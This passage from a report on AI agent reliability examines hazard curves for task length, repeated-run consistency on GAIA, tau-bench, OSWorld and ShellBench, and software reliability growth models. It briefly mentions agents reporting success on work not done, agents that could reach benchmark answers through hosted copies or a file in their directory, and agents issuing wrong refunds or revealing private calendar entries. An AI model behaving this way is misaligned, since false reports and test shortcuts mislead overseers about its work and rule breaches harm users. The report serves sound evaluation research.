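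Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. k showed no clear relation to a model's size, and it was not lower in newer models. Newer models improved through a higher λ, which stretches the whole curve. If k stays the same and λ doubles, the horizon doubles at every success rate.

Hamilton inferred from this that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that people improve in this way much more than agents do. He suggested that developers may need to train models to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, because making them larger does not seem to achieve this. He cautioned that he was estimating two related numbers from limited data.

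Ord accepted the correction within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon but fails more often on shorter tasks, which should be easier.

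### What can a 27-hour agent do 99% of the time?

For an agent with the 27-hour 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of

27 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 27 hours × 0.0145,

or about 23 minutes. A Weibull curve raises the factor 0.0145 to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6 it becomes 0.00086, and the 99% horizon shrinks to about 84 seconds. In METR's logistic formula, a 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. With the slope estimated earlier for GPT-5, that gives about six minutes.

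| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 108-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, GPT-5's slope | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 24% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (the human value) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 31% |

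The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time differs by a factor of about two between constant hazard and a Weibull with k = 0.6, but the length for 99% success differs by a factor of 17. On one-hour tasks, the failure rate would be 2.5% under constant hazard, 6% under the logistic curve and 9% under the Weibull. Someone who delegates a thousand such tasks would therefore have to deal with between 25 and about 90 failures, depending on which model is right.

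The last row of the table calls for caution because it describes a person who completes half of all 27-hour tasks but fails one in a hundred one-second tasks. The human curve is probably either unreliable so far from most of the data or a reflection of a mixture of people and tasks, though people do sometimes fail trivial tasks.

The logistic figure also depends heavily on the slope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated slopes for leading models in two versions of METR's data. For a 27-hour horizon, those slopes give 99% horizons ranging from about 50 seconds to 26 minutes, so METR's curve is not always the more optimistic one.

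### Why the data cannot settle the shape

Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's logistic curve across 14 language models. Each curve fit seven of the models better, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide where the success rate is between 20% and 80%, which is the range that provides most of the information in the data. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

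In March 2026, METR (2026) tested a wider range of curves on tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, but the Weibull, most other logistic versions and a flexible local curve did similarly well.

One of those logistic versions caps success at 99.5% however short the task, on the reasoning that people also make occasional mistakes at trivial tasks. Adding that cap to the 27-hour example cuts the 99% horizon from six minutes to about two and a half, and leaves the agent with no 99.9% horizon. Lowering the maximum by half a percentage point hardly changes the curve near 50%, so METR's data can neither confirm nor rule out the cap.

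METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. A few such failures can change the whole curve. When METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though the change only improved the model's results.

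Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more tasks than METR's 228, which range from seconds to more than 20 hours of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail only about three tasks in each range. The share of broken or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because a share of 2% would reduce every agent's measured 99% horizon to zero.

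Errors in the human times also tend to flatten the curve and make k look lower than it is. If someone records a four-hour task as a one-hour task, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. METR tried to correct for this in its Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon. Calculated from those horizons, k rises from about 0.50 to 0.66. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain, but the result suggests that timing errors account for some of the apparent fall in the hazard.

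### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

METR's data record whether an agent had succeeded by the end of a task, for many tasks of different lengths. They don't track the hazard during a task, so they don't directly test Hamilton's reading. If that reading is right, and an agent that has worked well for several hours is unlikely to fail in the next one, a supervisor could concentrate on the early stages of a task.

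A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's overall success rates would be:

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
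| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

This agent's success rate falls from 73% at one hour to 36% at eight hours. If the overall hazard were constant, it would fall to about 8%. At eight hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so further length adds failures slowly. A Weibull curve fitted through the agent's 50% and 80% horizons would have k = 0.75, within Hamilton's range for AI models, even though the agent's hazard never falls during any task.

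Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Tasks of similar length do differ greatly in difficulty for AI, as METR found with GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the time a task takes humans determined an agent's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

Zhao proved that the mixture explanation can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever an agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. A hazard that rises during each task can produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the curve more precisely would therefore not show which explanation is right, because all of them can produce it.

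Repeated runs can help to show whether the hazard, the risk of failure at each point in a task, stays constant, falls or rises as the task goes on. If it is constant, two successful runs at a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run at an equally demanding two-hour task, because both require two hours of work without a failure. If the hazard falls, the single task would have to be longer than two hours for the chances to match. If it rises, the task would have to be shorter. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate this equivalent length.

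For all five leading models in METR's original data, the equivalent length was only about 1.2 to 1.35 hours, and the confidence intervals excluded two hours. This points to a rising hazard. The evidence from METR's revised data is weaker. The result held for three of five leading models where Zhao could compare runs started at different times, but for none of ten when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. None of his main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard.

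This finding may reflect fixed gaps in what an agent can do, rather than agents becoming more error-prone as they work. Zhao's method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others would also appear to have a steeply rising hazard, because its second run always repeats the result of its first. A fair test would give agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test with their running total, and found that errors became more frequent in models that did not think before answering.

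Even if the hazard per human hour really does fall as tasks get longer, the hazard per step the agent takes might not. METR says that its agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, and needs 60 steps for a task that takes a person one hour but only 240 for one that takes eight hours. Its success rate falls from 55% on the shorter task to 9% on the longer one. Measured in human time, its hazard is half as high on the longer task and a Weibull curve through the two points has a k of 0.67, even though its hazard per step is the same on both tasks.

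*InteractiveWorld* (2026) instead measures length by the number of actions in a reference solution. It tested eight models on 120 tasks. Average success was about 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest tasks of the same kind. The link between length and failure therefore holds even when length is not measured in human time, although longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The analysis fitted a straight line to the success rates, so it cannot show whether the chance of failing at each action rises or falls.

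A supervisor therefore has little reason to relax just because an agent has worked for several hours without an obvious mistake. To learn whether the risk has fallen, a developer would need to record when errors occur within a run and whether the agent repairs them, and METR's scores don't include this information.

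## Do more capable agents behave more consistently?

A longer time horizon means that an agent succeeds more often on average, but not necessarily that it gets the same result each time it receives the same task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested this on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They concluded that two years of rapidly rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. That conclusion depends heavily on how they score consistency. By a different calculation from the same data, the more accurate agents are much more likely to repeat their successes.

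### How the Princeton team tested agents

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tested each agent with five paraphrases of each instruction, with tool faults such as timeouts and server errors, and with harmless format changes such as a renamed data field. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4o then checked the records for rule violations and graded their severity.

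The overall reliability score is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for consistency, predictability and robustness. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but very costly failure. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives these figures for three of the models, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
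|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 47% | 71% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Similar order of actions between runs | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

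The GPT-5.2 column shows results at the model's default setting. The team also tested GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, so some of the gap between it and GPT-5.5 may come from how long each model reasoned.

### What improved

Calibration improved most. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Older models were usually far too confident, but the newer Claude models in particular stated confidence much closer to their actual success rates.

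Discrimination is the chance that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. It has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent scored only 0.57. That agent's confidence scores gave a fairly good estimate of how many of its answers were wrong, but little indication of which ones. A user who checked only its least confident answers would find only slightly more mistakes than by checking the same number at random.

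Robustness to paraphrase varied widely. On GAIA, the weakest agent lost about a third of its accuracy on reworded questions, while another lost none. Robustness to tool faults was close to perfect for most agents. However, the software selected only a fifth of tool calls for a fault, then retried each of them itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An agent would therefore see a fault in only about 2% of its calls, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents cope well with unreliable tools.

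More capable agents also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 did so on 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

The remaining violations were only slightly less severe. The team weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. Claude 3 Haiku's violations averaged 0.70. GPT-5.5's averaged 0.60 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but it broke so few rules that this average is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate, yet both averages are above the medium level.

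Consistency improved least. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

### Why the overall score moves so little

Overall reliability rises from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the highest-scoring agent. About three-quarters of that rise comes from predictability. Robustness had little room to improve because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 on it.

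A different problem with outcome consistency is that it can fall when an agent improves. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets 0.64. If its success rate rises to 50%, its score falls to 0, although no user would prefer the earlier version. At 90%, the score returns to 0.64.

The GAIA results have this U shape. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84, which is high because it nearly always fails. Three agents with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% have the same consistency score.

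An earlier version of the metric was even harsher because a mistake in the formula gave any task with mixed results a score of 0. The metric was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The team corrected this in the final version of the paper. It also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including websites that host copies of the benchmark and a file in the agent's own directory that contained the correct answer.

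After these changes, the team still found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The tracker doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The comparison may also be unfair to newer models. The team set each model's temperature, which controls how random its text is, to zero where possible. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which don't let users change this setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. The extra randomness could have lowered their consistency scores.

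### How often does a success repeat?

A user who has watched an agent complete a task may want to know how likely it is to complete the same task again. The published figures are enough to work this out. If C is the outcome consistency over five runs and a is the average accuracy, the chance that two runs at the same task give different results is

D = 0.625 × (1 − C).

Half of these mixed pairs begin with a success and half with a failure, so

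chance that a success repeats = 1 − D / 2a

chance that a failure repeats = 1 − D / 2(1 − a).

On GAIA this gives:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | A success repeats | A failure repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.84 | 61% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 80% | 66% |
| Most accurate agent | 79% | 0.84 | 94% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same consistency score, but a success by GPT-5.5 is much more likely to happen again. Across all 15 agents, higher accuracy goes with more repeatable successes. A success repeats 60% to 78% of the time for the seven agents with an accuracy below 35%, 80% to 86% for the four between 46% and 63%, and 93% to 94% for the four above 68%.

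Some of this rise is automatic, because an agent that succeeds more often will also repeat its successes more often, even if it has the same chance of success on every task. One way to remove this effect is to calculate the share of the variation in an agent's results that comes from differences between tasks rather than luck on a particular run. The share is 0% for an agent like B in the first section, which has the same independent chance on every task, and 100% for an agent like A, which always solves the same tasks. On GAIA, it averages 54% for the seven least accurate agents and is between 70% and 77% for the four most accurate.

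The most capable agents still seem more consistent after this correction, though the gain is moderate. GPT-5.5 is an exception at 46%, well below several less accurate agents.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports a similar pattern in agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. It uses OSWorld, a set of tasks in office software and web browsers. The last column below shows the chance that, after one successful run, two more runs would both succeed. It is calculated as pass^3 divided by the average success rate.

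| Agent | Average success | All three runs succeed | Two more successes after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 23% | 13% | 55% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 87% |

The order is the same in every column. The agents did not all use the same harness, so the differences can't come from the models alone.

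Other work on coding agents also suggests that more capable agents behave more consistently. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares four models on 50 software tasks, with five runs per task. Claude's behaviour varied least between runs, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, and the order was the same on a question-answering benchmark. On ten of the software tasks, accuracy was 58% for Claude, 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama. These results concern repeated runs of the same task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the consistency of an agent's behaviour across different tasks does not follow accuracy in the same way.

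### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

As the first section described, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this objection holds only for a perfect agent. They expect agents to remain far from perfect on realistic tasks, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve.

Their own data support the objection more strongly than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicted reliability perfectly. You could therefore estimate an agent's overall reliability quite well from its accuracy alone.

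But the correlation on GAIA alone is about 0.76, and between accuracy and outcome consistency on GAIA it is only 0.31. The U shape partly explains that low figure, but agents of similar accuracy can also differ a lot in consistency. GPT-5.5 gets 63% of GAIA's questions right with a consistency of 0.60, while one agent with 55% accuracy has a consistency of 0.76 and another with 69% accuracy has 0.84. Repeated runs would give a company choosing between these agents information that accuracy alone does not.

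The objection also applies more to some parts of reliability than to others. On GAIA, the three most accurate agents were worse than most of the weaker ones at telling their successes from their failures. This may be because a better agent solves the obviously hard tasks, so the mistakes it still makes are difficult to notice.

### Newer models on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation of models. It used 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, written from patterns in more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. Twelve models attempted the tasks in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each, for a total of 53,100 runs in November 2026. A run passed only if it met every correctness and safety criterion.

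| Result of three attempts at a task | GPT-6 Astra | Average of all combinations of model and harness |
|---|---|---|
| All three passed | 48.8% | 28.2% |
| Some passed | 26.3% | 33.0% |
| None passed | 24.9% | 38.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. After one success, its other two attempts both succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 64% on average. It also had fewer mixed results. Still, a user who saw it succeed once couldn't count on the other two attempts, because at least one of them failed 22% of the time.

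Some mixed results come from the grading. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, its verdict changed on six. The pass mark was also strict. In 531 attempts to choose a restaurant for a dinner party, agents picked the right one 522 times, but only 152 attempts passed. Most of the rest failed only because the agent did not name the files that supported its choice.

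Of the 53,100 runs, 8,340 failed at least one safety criterion. Of these, 2,589 met every criterion for correctness, so an agent can do the job and still, for example, reveal a private calendar entry in its reply. The three models with the highest success rates failed a safety criterion least often, in 9% to 12% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had one of the lowest success rates, failed one in 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon was an exception to this pattern, ranking fourth for success but failing a safety criterion in 21% of runs, more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

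Ten of the 362 safety criteria accounted for 39% of all safety failures. In one task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment for freight. In another, 79% failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school, but an answer that didn't mention the child also counted as a failure. Human reviewers checked 17 of the safety failures and agreed with only 10. The true failure rate is therefore probably lower than the rate measured across the 8,340 runs, but 17 cases are too few to estimate by how much.

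### What makes repeated runs differ

The OSWorld study also looked for the causes of inconsistency. Over ten runs of each task, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, despite having the same instructions.

Removing the randomness in how models generate text, an obvious possible cause of inconsistency, had mixed effects. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen. Qwen may have done worse because some randomness helps an agent adapt when the computer behaves slightly differently. Changes to the screen's appearance that didn't affect the task lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61% to 56%.

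Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what the grading program would check, GPT-5's share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's from 61% to 67%. Part of the apparent unreliability on these tasks came from instructions with several reasonable readings, only one of which counted as correct. People at work rarely have a grading program, so the nearest practical equivalent may be an agent that asks questions when a request is unclear.

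The researchers also gave agents a plan based on what had worked in earlier runs. After two rounds of this, GPT-5 solved 65% of tasks in all three runs. Claude did slightly worse with the plans than without them. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it often works by writing code, whose effects their software had trouble detecting.

### Are the remaining failures random or systematic?

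A second attempt will probably succeed if an agent's failures are random, but will fail if they are systematic. To measure the mix of random and systematic failures, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes. It calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

For a task that an agent either passes or fails, with success rate p, this division can be written as

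1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The left side is the failure rate, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance, in that order. If an agent never solves a task, its failure rate is all bias. If it succeeds 90% of the time, variance makes up nine-tenths of its 10% failure rate. Over a set of tasks, the share due to variance equals the chance that a second attempt at a task succeeds after the first has failed.

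The GAIA figures therefore give this share directly. It averages 13% for the seven least accurate agents and 20% for the four most accurate, and reaches 34% for GPT-5.5. Better agents' failures are a little more random, but most are still systematic. The four most accurate agents fail on 21% to 32% of attempts overall, but when they retry a task they have just failed, they fail again 76% to 84% of the time.

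METR's results for GPT-5 are similar. Among tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third and never solved another third. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of its failures came from the tasks it never solved. In ShellBench, two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from tasks it failed on all three attempts.

The mix of systematic and random failures depends on how hard the tasks are for the agent. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. At most a quarter of its failures came from the scenario it never passed, so most were at least partly due to chance. However, the researchers had chosen a model likely to produce unstable results. An agent's failures will look more systematic on a benchmark with more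 tasks beyond its ability.

A known weakness can also cause failures that are unpredictable on any one attempt. Suppose a model misreads one image in ten, at random, and makes no other mistakes. Nobody can predict which images it will misread, and a second attempt will probably succeed, but the developers still know that its image reading needs to improve.

Wrong answers may also become more alike as models improve from a low level. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares 14 models on difficult engineering questions. The mid-ranked models mostly erred by using recognisable textbook shortcuts where they did not apply. The two weakest models solved none of the 25 questions, and most of their failures were of no identifiable kind.

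An agent's mistakes can be harder to catch when they are the same on every run than when they vary. *Consistency Amplifies* (March 2026) highlights such repeated failures. A user who runs the agent three times and gets the same wrong answer each time may take the agreement as confirmation. A high consistency score is therefore reassuring only if the agent is also usually right.

Systematic failures are easier for developers to find than random ones. A task that an agent always fails will show up in a single test run, while an error that occurs on 2% of attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five runs. Random failures also make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a rise of two percentage points in a coding agent's success rate takes about nine runs through a benchmark of 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point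 rise takes about 36.

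## Can software reliability growth models predict an agent's failure rate?

Reliability growth models forecast how a program's failure rate will fall as people find and remove its faults. Engineers have used them since the 1970s, and Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, counts more than a hundred. Such a model could in principle forecast how often a deployed agent will fail as its developers repair its harness, but nobody appears to have published a fit for an agent built on a language model. The approach is much less suited to cases where developers replace the agent's language model, because the new model is a different program, not a repaired version of the old one.

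### How the models work

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program starts with N faults, all equally likely to cause a failure. Programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes one. After i fixes,

failure rate = φ(N − i),

where φ is the rate at which a single fault causes failures. Every fix lowers the rate by the same amount. A program with 20 faults, each causing one failure per 100 hours on average, fails 0.2 times an hour at first, 0.1 times an hour after ten fixes and never after twenty.

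The Goel–Okumoto model treats failures as random events and gives the number expected by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the number of failures expected if testing went on forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt), which falls by the same percentage every week. On average, the failure rate follows the same path as in the Jelinski–Moranda model, but this model treats the initial number of faults as uncertain.

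In the Musa–Okumoto model, early fixes help more than later ones, because users run some parts of a program far more often than others. The expected number of failures by running time τ is

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θτ),

where λ₀ is the starting failure rate. Each failure and its repair lower the rate by roughly a fraction θ of its current value, so the rate keeps falling but the supply of faults never runs out.

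The power law is older: Duane noticed it in hardware tests in the 1960s, and Crow later gave it a statistical form. The expected number of failures by time t is c·t^g, where c sets the scale and g the shape. Failures become rarer as testing goes on if g is below 1, and the failure rate stays constant if g is 1.

### A worked fit

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 similar tasks a week, and its developers remove the cause of every failure at once. In the first four weeks they count 48, 36, 27 and 20 failures. (The numbers are invented.)

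Each week has about three-quarters as many failures as the week before, so in the Goel–Okumoto model e^(−b) is 0.75 and b is about 0.29 per week. The 48 failures in the first week should equal a(1 − 0.75), so a is 192. The developers have removed 131 faults, so about 61 remain.

The table compares this fit with the best fits of two other models to the same four weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Forecast for week 12 |
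|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 48 | 36 | 27 | 20 | |
| Goel–Okumoto | 48 | 36 | 27 | 20 | 2 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 49 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Power law | 50 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 17 |

All three curves fit the data to within the random variation normal for such counts, but their forecasts for week 12 imply failure rates of 0.2%, 0.9% and 1.7%. A developer who needed a rate below 0.5% could not tell from these four weeks of data whether repairs would achieve it by then.

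Judging software reliability growth models by how plausible their assumptions sound has not worked well. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends fitting several models, checking each one's past forecasts against what then happened, and correcting for any consistent bias. The model that has been most accurate so far may not remain the most accurate.

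### Why later fixes help less

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testers are left with the rare ones. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Xingyu Zhao (2026) recounts a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

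The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to how much more reliable a program has become. But rare faults do matter in widely used software. A fault that causes a given installation to fail once every 5,000 years on average will cause about one failure a year across 5,000 installations.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived a worst case that holds whatever the rates of the individual faults. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate λ, and programmers remove it after the first one. The chance that it is still there after running time t is e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. A frequent fault has almost certainly gone by then, and a very rare one adds little. The worst fault is one with λ = 1/t, which adds 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has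 an expected failure rate of at most

N / (e·t).

With 100 initial faults, the bound after 1,000 hours is one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours it is one every 272 hours. Cutting the guaranteed failure rate to a tenth always takes ten times as much running time.

In the worked example, 192 initial faults would give a bound of about 6 failures a week at week 12. The Goel–Okumoto forecast of 2 is below this bound, but the Musa–Okumoto forecast of 9 exceeds it because that model sets no limit on the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming, as earlier research had suggested, that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

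Finding N is the hard part for agents. Developers can estimate the number of mistakes in a harness from experience with similar code, but there is no agreed way to count the faults in a language model, where one weakness may affect thousands of tasks.

### Do the assumptions hold for agents?

Growth models assume a stable operational profile, meaning that the mix of tasks stays the same, so that a falling failure count reflects a better program and not easier work. Agents rarely have a stable profile, because people give them harder tasks as the agents improve. Changing the mix can have a large effect on the failure rate. Xingyu Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The model would fail on 13% of a user's requests if nine in ten resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, and on 41% if those proportions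 were reversed.

Those results come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated its operational profiles from benchmarks because it had no data on real use. A company that runs its own agent could do better by counting how often it receives each kind of request. It could then test difficult tasks more often than they occur and weight the results by the tasks' real frequencies. Without the weighting, a test designed to expose faults will usually overestimate the failure rate in use.

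The models also assume that somebody notices each failure. An agent can report success on work it has not done, and a plausible wrong answer may go unchallenged for months. Suppose an agent's true failures fall from 100 to 80 per 1,000 tasks, but users notice 80% of the earlier failures and only 40% of the later ones, which are subtler. The developers would log a fall from 80 failures to 32. A growth model fitted to that log would predict a much more reliable agent than the one users have.

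This example is realistic. Xingyu Zhao describes a study of earlier language models in which Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of the errors, especially on difficult questions.

Another assumption is that fixes work and add no new faults. In a separate model, Goel and Okumoto let each fix succeed only with probability p. If half the fixes work, the failure rate takes twice as long to fall by any given amount. New faults are a bigger problem because, in the long run, the failure rate can't fall below the rate at which they arrive. If the changes made each week add five faults to the program in the worked example, its failure rate will level off at five failures a week, however long the developers keep repairing it.

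Yim studied seven years of outages in continually updated machine-learning services used by billions of devices. Outages fell substantially after about 40 months but rose at times. Yim traced 18.6% of outages in the last three years to experiments and 9.0% to migrations, which suggests that changes to the services often caused failures. Yim concludes that growth models with one parameter are too simple for such software, because bugs arrive and disappear at different rates. The evidence is indirect, since Yim fitted standard probability distributions to the timing of outages and did not test the growth models' forecasts.

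An agent gives developers even more ways to introduce a fault. If they add a sentence to its instructions to prevent one mistake, that sentence applies to every task, including those the agent used to do well. Retraining the model can change its behaviour on any task.

Finally, the models assume that developers are repairing one program. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) argue that an agent's "program" includes its prompts, tools, memory and policies as well as its code. The agent may rewrite some of these as it works, so two customers who started with the same agent can end up with different ones. The model's supplier may also update it. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise developers to record every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, because evidence about the previous version may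 no longer apply.

### Repairing an agent and replacing its model

These assumptions are most nearly true when a company keeps one version of a model, gives its agent the same kind of work and repairs only the harness. Developers can fix some harness faults permanently. For example, Replit separated live data from development work, which protects that data whichever model runs the agent. Pan and colleagues suggest also counting retraining, revised policies and tighter permissions as repairs, and comparing the failure rate before and after each one.

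Even then, the model will make some mistakes that no change to the harness prevents. If these occur at a constant rate r, the Goel–Okumoto failure rate becomes

r + abe^(−bt).

Repairs can bring the failure rate down to r but no further. Early data may not reveal this floor. In the worked example, a model with a floor of 10 failures a week predicts 48, 35, 26 and 20 failures in the first four weeks, which fits about as well as the other curves. But it forecasts 10 failures in week 12, while the version without a floor forecasts 2. If the floor exists, developers who extrapolated the early improvement would expect an agent five times as reliable as the one they get.

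When a new model replaces an old one, developers are no longer removing faults from a fixed set. The new model may solve most of the tasks the old one failed but fail some that the old one could do. "Growth" then means only that successive models fail less often on the same set of tasks. METR's time horizons show this kind of growth. Extrapolating them assumes that AI companies will keep finding improvements at the same pace, which does not depend on how many faults remain in any particular model.

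Reliability may also improve at different rates in different settings from one model generation to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved moderately on τ-bench's closed simulation and more slowly on GAIA's open-ended tasks. A company can run its old and new models on the same saved requests and count the failures that disappear and the new ones that appear.

### What researchers have fitted so far

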